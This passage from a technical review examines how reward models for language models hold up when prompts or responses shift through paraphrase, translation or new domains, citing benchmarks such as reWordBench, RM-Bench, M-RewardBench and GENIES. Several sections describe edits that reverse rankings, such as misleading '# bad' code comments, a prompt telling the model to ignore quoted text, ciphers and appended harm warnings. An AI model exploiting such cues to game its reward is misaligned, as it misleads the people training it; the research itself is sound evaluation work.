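Two low scores give a high energy, which the method treats as a sign of unfamiliar input. Such detectors are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shifted pair gets a higher energy than a randomly chosen original pair, which is 50% by chance. AUROC was about 73% for translated responses, 63% for translated prompts and 77% when both were translated. The detector is therefore too weak to flag individual pairs reliably. Even with both translated, it had a false-positive rate of 60% at a true-positive rate of 95%.

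The method has a problem because the energy depends on the level of the scores, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine. In practice, though, the levels aren't arbitrary. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) reports that a linear model can predict with high fidelity, from the prompt alone, the average score that a language model's responses will earn. But if the level reflects how good the responses to a prompt usually are, two poor English summaries can have the same high energy as two translated ones, so the energy score can't distinguish unfamiliar responses from bad ones.

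### Why a new prompt may change the ranking less

Any reward can be written as a sum of three parts:

r(x, y) = c(x) + g(y) + h(x, y)

Here c depends only on the prompt, g only on the response, and h on how the two fit together. When we compare two responses to the same prompt, c cancels, so a new prompt can change their order only through h. New responses can change the order through both g and h. If h is small compared with g, the model's ranking will barely depend on the prompt.

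Ordinary training does little to prevent this. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that a preference data set usually contains each pair of responses only once, with one prompt. The loss falls whenever the gap between the two responses' scores widens, and the model can widen that gap without using the prompt.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gives an example in which both c and h are visible. The researchers used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter reward model, to score identical responses under prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. Responses a language model had written for the "white" version of a prompt scored 0.331 higher under that version than under the "black" version. Responses written for the "black" version also scored higher under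 the "white" version, but only by 0.153. The increase shared by both kinds of response cancels when they are compared under the same prompt, but the remaining difference of 0.178 could reverse the order of two responses with close scores. So this reward model uses the prompt, though part of the prompt's effect wouldn't show up in ranking accuracy.

The part of the score that cancels within a prompt can still matter when responses to different prompts are compared. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used six reward models to pick the best 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts. They then subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A prompt shift could therefore worsen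 training data filtered from such a pool without affecting ranking accuracy.

### Swapping or removing the prompt

The most direct way to find out how much the prompt matters is to replace it and keep the responses. Mao and colleagues did this with QRM-Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, on two of the data sets used to train it. When they swapped in prompts drawn at random from the same data, the score gaps between the two responses in each pair still centred on their original values.

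The test has two weaknesses, so this result may be less bad for the reward model than it looks. The test uses training pairs, which the model may have partly memorized. Also, switching to a random prompt usually makes both responses irrelevant, so it isn't obvious what the new gap between their scores should be. The clearer and more accurate of two irrelevant responses may still deserve the higher score.

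In another experiment, Mao and colleagues avoided the second problem by changing the prompt so that the worse response became the better one. They copied half of the pairs in SHP, an open preference data set, and added a length instruction to each copied prompt. The new prompt asked for a response as short as possible if the longer response had originally won, and for one as long as possible otherwise. They reversed the label in each copy.

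A reward model with 1 billion parameters, trained only on the original data, scored 52.0% on RewardBench, a fixed set of preference pairs on chat, safety and reasoning. With the copies added, it scored 46.4%. The part of its scores that didn't depend on the prompt came to favour the responses that had lost in the original data. If the model had learned to apply the reversed preferences only under the new instructions, the copies should have done little harm to its judgment of ordinary prompts. The model was close to chance even without the copies, so this is evidence only about a weak reward model.

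Mao and colleagues measure the prompt-free part of a gap by finding the number to subtract so that the predicted preference averages exactly 50% over the prompts that could have led to the two responses. Suppose there are two equally likely prompts, and the prompt affects only the margin by which response A beats B, which is 3 points under one and 1 point under the other. The prompt-free gap is 2, and the remaining +1 and −1 are due to the prompts.

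Averaging each response's score over the prompts would be simpler, but it is unsafe because the levels and scales of the scores are arbitrary. In an example by Mao and colleagues, one response scores a million on 0.1% of prompts and zero on the rest, while the other scores zero on that 0.1% and one on the rest. The first averages 1,000 and the second 0.999, yet the second scores higher on 99.9% of prompts.

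Mao and colleagues used their measure to postpone training on pairs that already had a large prompt-free gap. This brought the 1-billion-parameter model back to 51.6%. In a larger experiment, with 300,000 ordinary comparisons and an 8-billion-parameter model, the method raised average RewardBench accuracy from 72% to 82%. RewardBench differs from the training data in both prompts and responses, so this result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better use of the prompt. The method also assumes that the reward is the sum of its two parts, which Mao and colleagues name as its main limitation.

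Results in mathematics are rather different. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that estimate whether a worked solution is correct. They sampled several solutions to each question, used the reward model to select one, and counted how often the selected solution was right. They then repeated the selection with the question removed or replaced with one from another problem. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of maths problems. The first two rows use 16 solutions per question and the others use eight. An outcome model scores whole solutions, while a process model scores each step.

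| Reward model | No selection | Original question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, outcome | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, process | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Without the question, the reward models kept most of the benefit of selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models judge whether a solution is consistent and don't really understand the problem. But with the wrong question, three of the four models lost all or nearly all of the benefit. A reward model that ignored the question would have chosen the same solutions in all three conditions.

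Removing the question may do little harm because a worked solution usually repeats the important numbers and often restates the goal. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses this overlap by training a decoder to recover the prompt from the response, to steer a reward model towards signals that depend on the prompt. A wrong question, by contrast, contradicts the solution. The random prompts of LeVine and colleagues are closer to a missing question than to a wrong one, which may be why they did less harm than expected.

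These maths models learn from solutions labelled correct or incorrect, unlike the reward models in the other experiments, which learn from preference pairs. Still, the results make it hard to claim that reward models in general ignore the prompt. Reward models seem to use the prompt when it plainly conflicts with the response, and to rely on the response otherwise.

So a small fall in accuracy under new prompts isn't necessarily a good sign. A reward model whose scores didn't depend on the prompt would lose no accuracy if someone translated the prompt. But it would get exactly 50% on any test that shows the same two responses under two prompts that call for opposite choices. In summarization, the instruction is nearly always *Summarize this post*, and a reader can judge much of a summary's quality, such as its grammar and clarity, without seeing the post. Prompts should matter more when they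 set the requirements, as in *RMGAP* (2026), where each of four responses is the right choice for a different prompt.

### Unequal shifts and damaged text

The finding that new responses reduce accuracy more than new prompts do comes from one small reward model and one task. LeVine and colleagues left other models and other kinds of shift, such as style and subject, to later work. The newer experiments with larger models help explain the result, but they swap or remove prompts and don't repeat the crossed design.

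Translation may also have reversed some of the true preferences, since one mistranslated detail can make the better of two short summaries the worse one. If the model's true accuracy is still 72.3%, and translation reverses preferences independently of the model's errors, each 1% of reversed pairs lowers measured accuracy by 0.446 points. About 15% of pairs would have to be reversed to explain the whole 6.6-point fall, and about 4.5% to explain the 2.0-point fall for prompts.

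Fifteen percent is a high rate of reversed labels, but not an absurd one for data in which many pairs are close in quality. Reversed labels probably explain only part of the fall in accuracy. They are a much worse problem at the highest rates of random editing, where the curves show changes in the scores more than changes in accuracy.

Even with perfect labels, the same treatment can shift prompts and responses by different amounts. Each comparison has one prompt and two responses, so translating the responses changes two texts, while translating the prompt changes only one. Random edits at 25% also affect a long post and a short summary differently. A reader can often still follow the post because it may mention its main point several times, while the summary may mention it only once.

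Measured by energy score, translated responses were further from the original data than translated prompts. But the energy score depends on the reward model's own scores, so a model that makes little use of the prompt will show only a small shift when the prompt changes. A measure independent of the reward model would be a better common scale. For example, one could choose the editing rates so that people's agreement with the original labels falls equally in both conditions, then compare how much accuracy the reward model loses in each. Lin and colleagues' separate tests of prompt shift and response shift avoid damaged text, but they don't put the two shifts on a common scale either.

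## Rewording and translation

A good paraphrase or translation changes most of the words in a response but keeps its meaning. The better of two responses should still be better, so a reward model that scores responses on content should rank the pair as before. A drop in accuracy suggests that the model is sensitive to wording, unless the rewriting changed which response is better.

### Changing the wording of a benchmark

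In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) rewrote the preference pairs of RewardBench in 28 ways. Some changes follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of every text. Others imitate everyday noise, including typing errors, a paraphrase by Llama 3 70B, and five rounds of translation into Spanish and back. The rest target code, mathematics and safety. Most of the changes apply equally to both responses, so they shouldn't alter which one is better.

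The researchers tested ten models from the top of the December 2024 RewardBench rankings. Seven give each response a score, and three are generative reward models, which are language models prompted to name the better response. The table shows one of each kind, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B. The starting accuracy varies because each change applies only to some of the pairs.

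| Change | 8B, gives scores | 70B, generative |
|---|---|---|
| One word deleted from each text | 91% → 89% | 92% → 90% |
| Typing errors in 30% of words | 91% → 87% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Five round trips through Spanish | 90% → 75% | 92% → 79% |
| Letters swapped for identical-looking ones | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
| Prompt in a simple letter cipher | 91% → 66% | 95% → 86% |
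| Answer formats exchanged (maths) | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
| "# bad" after each line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 99% → 99% |
| "# bad" in the correct program, "# good" in the faulty one | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |
| Each program followed by the other one | 93% → 15% | 99% → 49% |

Accuracy falls most on code. Comments don't affect what a program does, and the appended program never runs because it comes after a return statement. When both programs carry the comment "# bad", accuracy doesn't change. Comments lower accuracy only when they favour the faulty program, and the 8-billion-parameter model then scores that program higher in most pairs.

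The fall in mathematics accuracy reveals a flaw in RewardBench. Its correct solutions always have the final answer in a LaTeX box, and its wrong solutions always have it under an "# Answer" heading, so a reward model can score well by recognizing the box. After Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model lost more than 20 points, while InternLM2-20B-Reward stayed at about 95%. The two models had scored nearly the same on the original test, although only the Skywork model depended much on the format.

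A fluent paraphrase lowers this Skywork model's accuracy by 16 points, while typing errors in almost a third of the words lower it by only 4. One likely reason is that typing errors leave a response's length, structure and tone intact, while Llama 3 paraphrases both responses in the same style. That removes any stylistic cues the reward model was using. It may also remove real differences in quality, for instance by tidying up a clumsy response, and some loss of accuracy would then be legitimate. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of paraphrases by hand.

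Several of the changes affect only the prompt. In one, the prompt quotes the better response, followed by an instruction to ignore the quotation and then the original instruction. This lowered the accuracy of URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B from 87% to 44%. The test isn't quite fair, since a person might also mark down a response that copies text meant to be ignored. The cipher is a fairer test because the decoded prompt is identical to the original. It lowered the accuracy of GRM-Llama3-8B from 92% to 28%, far below chance, and that of the other nine models by 5 to 26 points. Changing only the prompt can therefore reduce accuracy greatly, although translating prompts had little effect in the experiment by LeVine and colleagues.

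Meaningless changes can also raise accuracy. Repeating phrases like "and true is true" at the end of each text raised QRM-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy from 71% to 83%. Differences of this size also affect which model ranks highest. Among the seven models that give scores, the one with the highest original accuracy was no longer first under 18 of the 28 changes.

### What training on paraphrases recovers

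Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. They used HelpSteer2, an open data set in which people rated responses numerically, and minimized

loss = ( r(x, y) − s )² + α · ( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )²

where s is the human rating, ỹ is a paraphrase of the response y, and α sets the weight of the second term. They chose α = 10. The table compares this model with one trained on the ratings alone. The accuracy after rewording averages over all the changes that apply to each category.

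| RewardBench category | Standard, original → reworded | Trained on paraphrases, original → reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Chat Hard contains conversations with subtle differences. The researchers report that the method roughly halves the fall in accuracy there, from 16.6 points to 8.7. Over half of that improvement comes from a lower starting accuracy, while accuracy on reworded pairs rises by 3.6 points. In the safety category, the new model is less accurate both before and after rewording, so its smaller fall is no advantage. Wu and colleagues suggest that the lower accuracy is due to HelpSteer2's lack of safety examples.

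The gains extend to changes very unlike paraphrases. On Chat Hard, the average fall in accuracy under all the other changes shrank from 17.1 points to 8.9, while the fall under paraphrasing hardly moved, from 6.6 to 6.4. This is strange for a model trained on paraphrases, but the paraphrases themselves may cause the remaining loss by blurring the small differences that decide these pairs. Nobody has relabelled the paraphrased pairs to check.

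Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples, without the second term in the loss, gave smaller gains on reworded chat and reasoning pairs, so the extra data explains only part of the improvement. When the models were used to choose responses through best-of-64 sampling and related methods, Llama 3 70B judged the new model's choices better than the standard model's in up to 59% of cases.

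### Edits chosen to reverse a ranking

Wu and colleagues designed their changes without looking at any particular reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead describes a search for edits that make a given model fail. It defines preference instability on a pair as a case where the reward model ranks the pair correctly, but at least one edit reverses that ranking without changing the responses' content or which one people prefer. A flip rate found this way reflects the worst edits the search could find, so it will normally be higher than the rate for random paraphrases.

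The search for a paraphrase runs for up to 15 rounds and stops as soon as the ranking reverses. In each round, the researchers calculate which five tokens (words or parts of words) in each response most affect the score, and GPT-4o rewords the text at those points. A cruder method keeps the original wording but appends a warning to the better response, saying that it may be harmful, and an endorsement to the worse one. The researchers try five pairs of these sentences.

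The next table gives the results on 2,312 harmlessness pairs from Anthropic's preference data. Each model's flip rate is calculated over only the pairs it initially ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Initial accuracy | Flipped by paraphrase | Flipped by added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
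| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |

The two Skywork models, both from 2025, score 87.0% and 83.0% on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, so a high benchmark score does not protect a model against these edits. The flip rates still need careful interpretation. Beaver-7B starts close to chance, so many of its correct rankings were probably luck and rested on small score gaps. The search also starts only from correct rankings. A similar search among the wrong ones would presumably turn many of them right, so subtracting the flips from the initial accuracy would not give the model's true accuracy.

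The edits may not leave human preferences unchanged. In one published example, the edit turns a calm remark about using alcohol to relieve stress into one that begins with "Wow". The advice is the same, but the tone is more flippant, which some people would mind in a conversation about drinking. A warning that a response may be harmful could also affect preferences, because it gives information to readers who can't check the response.

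The same search on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, flipped between 63% and 85% of the Skywork models' correct rankings. These figures are harder to interpret because both models initially ranked only 28.4% of the pairs correctly. Some of their apparent errors may be labeling errors, because the researchers counted a generated answer as wrong if it scored as too different from a reference answer on an automatic measure. That rule can reject a true answer that is worded differently.

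The researchers used sparse autoencoders to repair the reward models in two ways, neither of which changes the reward models' weights. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, so each tends to stand for one recognizable concept. The first repair turns down the 200 features that the edits raise most. The second learns a correction to the score from all the features.

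The learned correction works well against the added sentences. For the larger Skywork model, it restored 81.3% of the rankings those sentences had reversed, and 68.7% when the sentences were not in its training data. It restored only 20.5% of the rankings reversed by paraphrases, and it spoiled 6.2% of the correct rankings on unedited pairs. Turning down selected features instead restored 29.5% of the paraphrased pairs but spoiled 14.2% of the unedited ones. In a test on another reward model, turning down 200 random features restored nearly as many paraphrased pairs as turning down the selected ones (34.8% against 35.4%). The method can remove the influence of an added sentence, but it hasn't isolated what makes reward models sensitive to ordinary rewording.

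### Correctness against style

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) varied the style of each response separately in *RM-Bench*, whereas a paraphrase changes the style of both at once. They used GPT-4o to write a correct and an incorrect response to each of 1,327 prompts, except for the harmful responses in the safety part, which came from a model without safeguards. Each response has three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine comparisons per prompt.

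Easy accuracy is the reward model's average accuracy on the three comparisons in which the correct response has the richer style. Normal accuracy covers the three in which the styles match, and hard accuracy covers the three in which the incorrect response has the richer style. The table shows four of the nearly 40 models that Liu and colleagues tested.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
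| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best average. To estimate roughly how much style affected its scores, suppose that the effect of correctness on the score gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that a richer style adds a fixed bonus. The normal accuracy then implies an average correctness effect of 0.67, while the easy and hard accuracies imply style bonuses of 0.56 and 0.75. By this estimate, a richer style was worth about as much as correctness on these pairs. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did better when the incorrect response was more elaborate.

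Style lowered accuracy the most in mathematics and code, where the Skywork model's hard accuracy was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. The labels in these areas are reliable because known answers and unit tests determine which response is correct. The chat part uses a narrower standard than what people ordinarily want. Its concise correct responses average 40 tokens, and its formatted incorrect ones average 489. Someone might reasonably prefer a long, useful answer with one factual error to a single correct sentence.

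These scores come from 2024 models and are weak evidence of how well current ones would do. But superficial cues could still outweigh content a year later, since the added sentences flipped a third of the 2025 Skywork models' correct rankings.

### One benchmark in 23 languages

Translation goes further than rewording, since it can replace every word and often the script. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate. People then checked the translations, and the researchers removed items with several translation errors or with concepts specific to English. This left the same 2,869 pairs in each language, so a difference in accuracy between languages can't come from a different choice of questions.

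About two dozen reward models all scored lower on the multilingual test than on the English one. Generative reward models lost about 3 points on average. Models that score responses with a separate output layer lost more than 8, as did implicit reward models. The ranking of the models changed little, with a correlation of 0.92 between English and multilingual scores.

For the ten best models, the average loss was about 6 points in each of chat, hard chat and safety, and about 2 in reasoning. The chat average is misleading because no model's loss was close to it. The seven generative models lost between 0.6 and 2.8 points, while the other three, all trained on preference pairs, lost 10.3, 20.4 and 20.8. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Gemma 2 9B, prompted as a judge, lost 0.6 points and the 8-billion-parameter URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B lost 20.8. The small loss in reasoning is easier to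 understand, since much of a program or a calculation looks the same in every language.

Reward models tended to do better in languages with more data. Averaged over all the models, accuracy ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese. The amount of data can't fully explain the differences, because Arabic has far more text available than several of the languages that scored higher. Accuracy was also higher in languages written in Latin or Cyrillic script, but these include many of the languages with the most data, and 23 languages are too few to separate the effect of script from that of data.

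How much accuracy varies between languages also depends on the model. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy stayed between 81.9% and 85.2% in all 23 languages, while URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B's ranged from 64.0% in Hebrew to 79.8% in Spanish. A model's average accuracy can stay steady even when many of its rankings change, because pairs it newly gets wrong are offset by pairs it newly gets right. Gureja and colleagues compared each model's choices pair by pair with its choices in English, and every model changed some of them.

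To test how much the translator mattered, the researchers repeated the experiment with NLLB 3.3B, an open model that translates less well than Google's. Accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower than with Google's translations. This difference is sizeable compared with the 3-point gap for generative models, but both translators are imperfect, so the comparison can't show how much accuracy a perfect translation would recover.

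### Training in one language and scoring in another

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on human judgments in one language and used it to improve a policy that writes in another, without using translated responses. The summarization experiments covered German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and the dialogue experiments covered English, Spanish and Russian. The reward models started from networks pretrained on many languages, so they had seen text in the policy's language but no preference data in it.

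Judges compared responses from the policy before and after improvement, so a 50% preference for the improved responses means no gain. For the best combinations of languages, people preferred the improved responses more than 70% of the time. In summarization, PaLM 2 preferred them 58.8% of the time on average across all 30 pairs of different languages. A more obvious method is to translate the preference data and train a new reward model in the policy's language, but this did slightly worse, at 57.5%, and needs a separate reward model for every language.

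More surprisingly, a reward model from another language sometimes worked better than one trained on judgments in the policy's own language. The researchers suggest that a reward model picks up accidental associations with particular words, and that a policy writing in the same language can exploit them, while a policy writing in another language hardly ever produces those words. They found some support for this using a simple formula that only counts words, which explained 65% of the variation in a reward model's scores in its own language and 63% in other languages. That difference is very small, so the explanation remains a guess.

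These win rates show that much of what a reward model learns carries over between languages. They don't measure ranking accuracy, so they are compatible with the losses on M-RewardBench. A reward model can lose several points of accuracy in a new language and still choose responses that beat unselected ones.

*Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) describes a design halfway between the two. The researchers translated 10,000 prompts and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write four new responses to each one. A reward model picked the best and worst of the four, and they trained the policy on these pairs with DPO in each language. Translation errors could therefore affect the prompts but not the responses, where errors are more likely to reverse labels.

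### Three reasons for a lower score

Accuracy can fall in another language because the reward model handles the language less well, which is a failure of the model. It can also fall without any such failure, because translation damaged the responses or because speakers of the language prefer different ones.

Translation can greatly reduce a reward model's accuracy even when the text ends up back in English. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B was tested on both *reWordBench* and M-RewardBench. In *reWordBench*, five round trips through Spanish lowered its accuracy on chat and safety pairs from 85% to 73%. On M-RewardBench, its multilingual gap on the same categories was about 8 points, weighting each category by its number of pairs. The round trips used a weaker translator and ten translation steps, so they surely did more damage than one pass through Google Translate. But they show that a loss as large as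 the multilingual gap can occur even when the reward model is given only English text.

Gureja and colleagues also asked native speakers to choose between the translated responses, and compared their choices with the original English labels. After data cleaning, the choices matched the labels for 94.2% of the sampled pairs in Hindi, 95.3% in Indonesian and 98.0% in Spanish. If translation really changed which response was better in every remaining Hindi disagreement, and a reward model's errors are unrelated to these disagreements, a model that matches native speakers' preferences 80% of the time would score 76.5% against the English labels, which is 3.5 points too low. The same calculation for Spanish gives a score 1.2 points too low. Wrong labels could explain most of the gap for generative models in some languages, but not the losses of 10 or 20 points in chat.

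Poor understanding of the language is the obvious explanation for those larger losses, and URM's weak result in Hebrew supports it. However, M-RewardBench also contains pairs of translations rated by human translators, so those labels apply to the texts the reward model reads. When choosing between the best and worst of five translations, URM was correct 92% of the time for translations into German and 94% for translations into Chinese, compared with 89% and 90% for translations into English. It can evidently read German and Chinese well enough to identify a bad translation. Judging whether a chat response is helpful may require more than that, or the model may have learned signs of helpfulness that are specific to English.

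Differences in people's preferences are the hardest to see in this data, partly because the cleaning removed some of them. Many of the native speakers' disagreements concerned safety pairs, where they chose a helpful but harmful response over a refusal. Gureja and colleagues treated these choices as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators, and changed the labels to fit the purpose of the test. This is sensible if the aim is to apply one standard across languages, but it makes the high agreement afterwards poor evidence that people in different countries want the same thing. Removing concepts specific to English had a similar effect, since preferences are most likely to differ on those topics.

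Bilingual annotators could separate the three causes. Suppose a reward model is 80% accurate in English and 70% accurate on the translated pairs with the original labels. The bilingual annotators judge each pair in English and, some weeks later, in translation. If they disagree with the original labels on 5% of the English pairs and 10% of the translated pairs, the 5% reflects different preferences and ordinary noise, and the increase is due mainly to translation. If the reward model then agrees with their labels on 74% of the translated pairs, 4 points of the apparent 10-point drop came from labels that no longer fit. The other 6 reflect the model's difficulty with the language, or pairs that translation has made closer in quality. A second group of annotators from the original population would show how much of the 5% disagreement in English is noise.

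Even an accurate translation reads differently from text originally written in the language, so this experiment would not fully show how the reward model handles native responses. Testing that requires responses that people or models wrote in the language, with labels from its speakers, like the summaries used in *Reuse Your Rewards*. In that data, Spanish annotators agreed with one another 67% of the time and English annotators 63%, so noisier labels don't explain lower accuracy in Spanish.

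## New domains and datasets

When a reward model is tested on a new subject, the prompts and responses both change. If the test pairs come from someone else's data set, the annotators and their instructions usually change as well. Accuracy then depends on both covariate shift and preference shift, as it does in most published tests across subjects and data sets.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

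Stiennon and colleagues tested their Reddit-trained reward models on news summaries, a shift that changed little besides the subject. The 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labellers agreed with each other, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed with them 62.4% of the time.

On news, the 6.7-billion-parameter model was 4.1 points more accurate than the 1.3-billion-parameter model. On Reddit, accuracy rose by about 1.8 points per doubling of size, which predicts a gap of 4.3 points for the 2.4 doublings between these models. Size therefore seems to have helped about as much on news as on Reddit, though two models are weak evidence.

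The labellers and the idea of a good summary stayed the same. The format of the judgments probably changed, because the public release contains direct comparisons for Reddit but only ratings from 1 to 7 for news. The responses also changed, and varied more in length for news. For Reddit, the researchers kept only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, so length varied little. For news, the average length of the rated summaries ranged from 127 characters for one system to 475 for another.

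The labellers scored long news summaries higher, partly because they covered more of the article. They gave an average of 6.23 to the first three sentences of the article and 5.54 to the much shorter reference summaries. The reward model also favoured longer summaries. When an edit improved a Reddit summary by shortening it, the larger model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. This bias was a fault on Reddit but may have raised the model's accuracy on news, so the good result on news is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks.

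### Sixty-nine shifts under one standard

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) uses 69 pairs of source and target datasets, built to find out what rule a reward model learns. The researchers trained LLaMA-30B, an open language model, on at most 650 examples from the source and tested it on the target. The better response is nearly always the one that follows the instruction, so the standard is meant to stay fixed while the prompts and responses change. The table gives an example of each of the eight kinds of shift.

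| Kind of shift | Trained on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Python programming | US history |
| Quality | Bad responses against worse ones | Pairs in which both responses are better |
| Difficulty | Easy pattern puzzles | Hard pattern puzzles |
| Similarity to internet text | Ordinary Python | Python with altered syntax |
| Encoding | English instructions | Spanish instructions |
| Context | Maths questions | Fiction about a character who is good at maths |
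| Unwanted persona | General instructions and exam questions | Prompts offering a reward for disobeying |
| Spurious cue | Pairs in which the better response is shorter | Pairs in which it is longer |

The first six kinds are meant as large changes of subject or form. A reward model trained on Python problems did well on US history, although Clymer and colleagues give its accuracy as 84% in one place and 90% in another. The last two kinds test for particular wrong rules, and similar training often failed on them. The next table shows the accuracy of reward models trained on ordinary subjects and tested on these last two kinds. For comparison, it also gives the accuracy of always choosing the response with the higher per-token probability under the original language model, and the accuracy from training on the target or a cleaned version of it.

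| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | More probable response | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US history | Requests for an unhelpful answer | 12.4% | 13.8% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | Reasoning questions with a tempting wrong answer | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100% |
| Python | Requests for a wrong answer to a science question | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% |
| Maths | Rewards for disobeying | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% |
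| Python | Questions that invite misconceptions | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% |
| Pattern puzzles | Responses that repeat a user's mistake | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% |

An accuracy of 12.4% is too far below chance to come from guessing. Reversing every choice would make this reward model 87.6% accurate, so it has learned a rule that separates the two responses well but ranks them in the wrong order. The history questions presumably never ask for a bad answer, so "choose the response that follows the instruction" and "choose the helpful response" produce the same labels on them, and adding more history questions would not distinguish the two rules. By contrast, the accuracy of 45.6% is close to chance, as one would expect from a rule that has little to do with the target.

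It is less clear what the reward models did learn. Their accuracy on the targets correlated strongly (0.7) with the accuracy of always choosing the more probable response. They also agreed with this rule on 70% of target pairs, but with the correct labels on only 66%. If they had learned to prefer probable text from the training pairs, the preference should have been stronger when those pairs more often favored the more probable response, but that relation was weak. When the better response in the training pairs was usually the less probable one, the correlation disappeared instead of reversing. Clymer and colleagues suggest, on what they describe as weak evidence, that training leads the models to rely on features common in the pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona.

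Larger LLaMA models did better when the subject or form changed, but on average they did no better on the probes. Adding a few target examples sometimes helped more than using a larger model. When 6 of the 650 training examples were target examples, accuracy on the test about repeating a user's mistake rose sharply. But the preference for short responses persisted even when a tenth of the training examples favoured long ones.

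The standard of judgment stayed more constant in some of the 69 shifts than in others. A student who checked samples from seven of the data sets agreed with the labels 93.8% of the time on average, but only 61% of the time for comments from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where the label marks the comment with more upvotes. Going from maths to ChangeMyView therefore changes the standard from correctness to popularity, so it is a preference shift as well as a change of subject.

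To separate the effect of training from what the language model could already do, Clymer and colleagues used a measure they call differential elicitation:

DE = (accuracy after source training − accuracy of the more probable response) / accuracy after target training

For the Python model on questions that invite misconceptions, this is (58.8 − 40.7) / 93.9, or 19%. Standard fine-tuning averaged 4% on the 15 benchmark shifts, where about 48% was possible, but these shifts were chosen partly because it did poorly on them. A method that changes no weights reached 12%. It takes the average difference between the model's internal activity on good and bad responses, and scores a new response by how well its activity aligns with that difference. This method was less accurate than fine-tuning when trained and tested on the same data (86% against 94%).

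### Students trained by a weaker model

A similar gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy appears in weak-to-strong training, where a small teacher model labels the data for a larger student model. Researchers use this setup as an analogy for people supervising AI systems whose work they can't fully check. They hope the student has enough ability from pretraining to do better than the labels it learns from.

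*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such gains carry over to other datasets. The researchers split each training set in half and trained a teacher model on the original ("gold") labels of one half. For each pair of responses in the other half, the teacher estimated the probability that the first was better, and the student model was trained on these estimates. One version used Llama models, with a 1-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student. The other used Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. For comparison, the researchers also trained the larger models on gold labels.

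They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and tested each reward model on all three in its group. Lengths in the table are averages in tokens.

| Data set | Judgments | Prompt | Preferred response | Preferred response is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | People choose between two responses | 162 | 56 | 59% |
| HelpSteer3 | Several people grade each preference | 565 | 389 | 56% |
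| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 rates several qualities | 182 | 275 | 56% |
| Anthropic Harmless | People choose between two responses | 149 | 38 | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safer response against less safe | 61 | 82 | 38% |
| RAIL | Several responsible-AI criteria | 137 | 47 | 34% |

Le and colleagues call a move between these data sets a preference shift, but it is also a covariate shift, because the prompts, the responses and their sources change along with the judges and their criteria. The researchers accept that their tests can't separate the causes. The next table uses results from their appendix for the large Llama model trained on gold labels. Each row uses a single test set, so the difficulty of the pairs doesn't vary between results in the same row.

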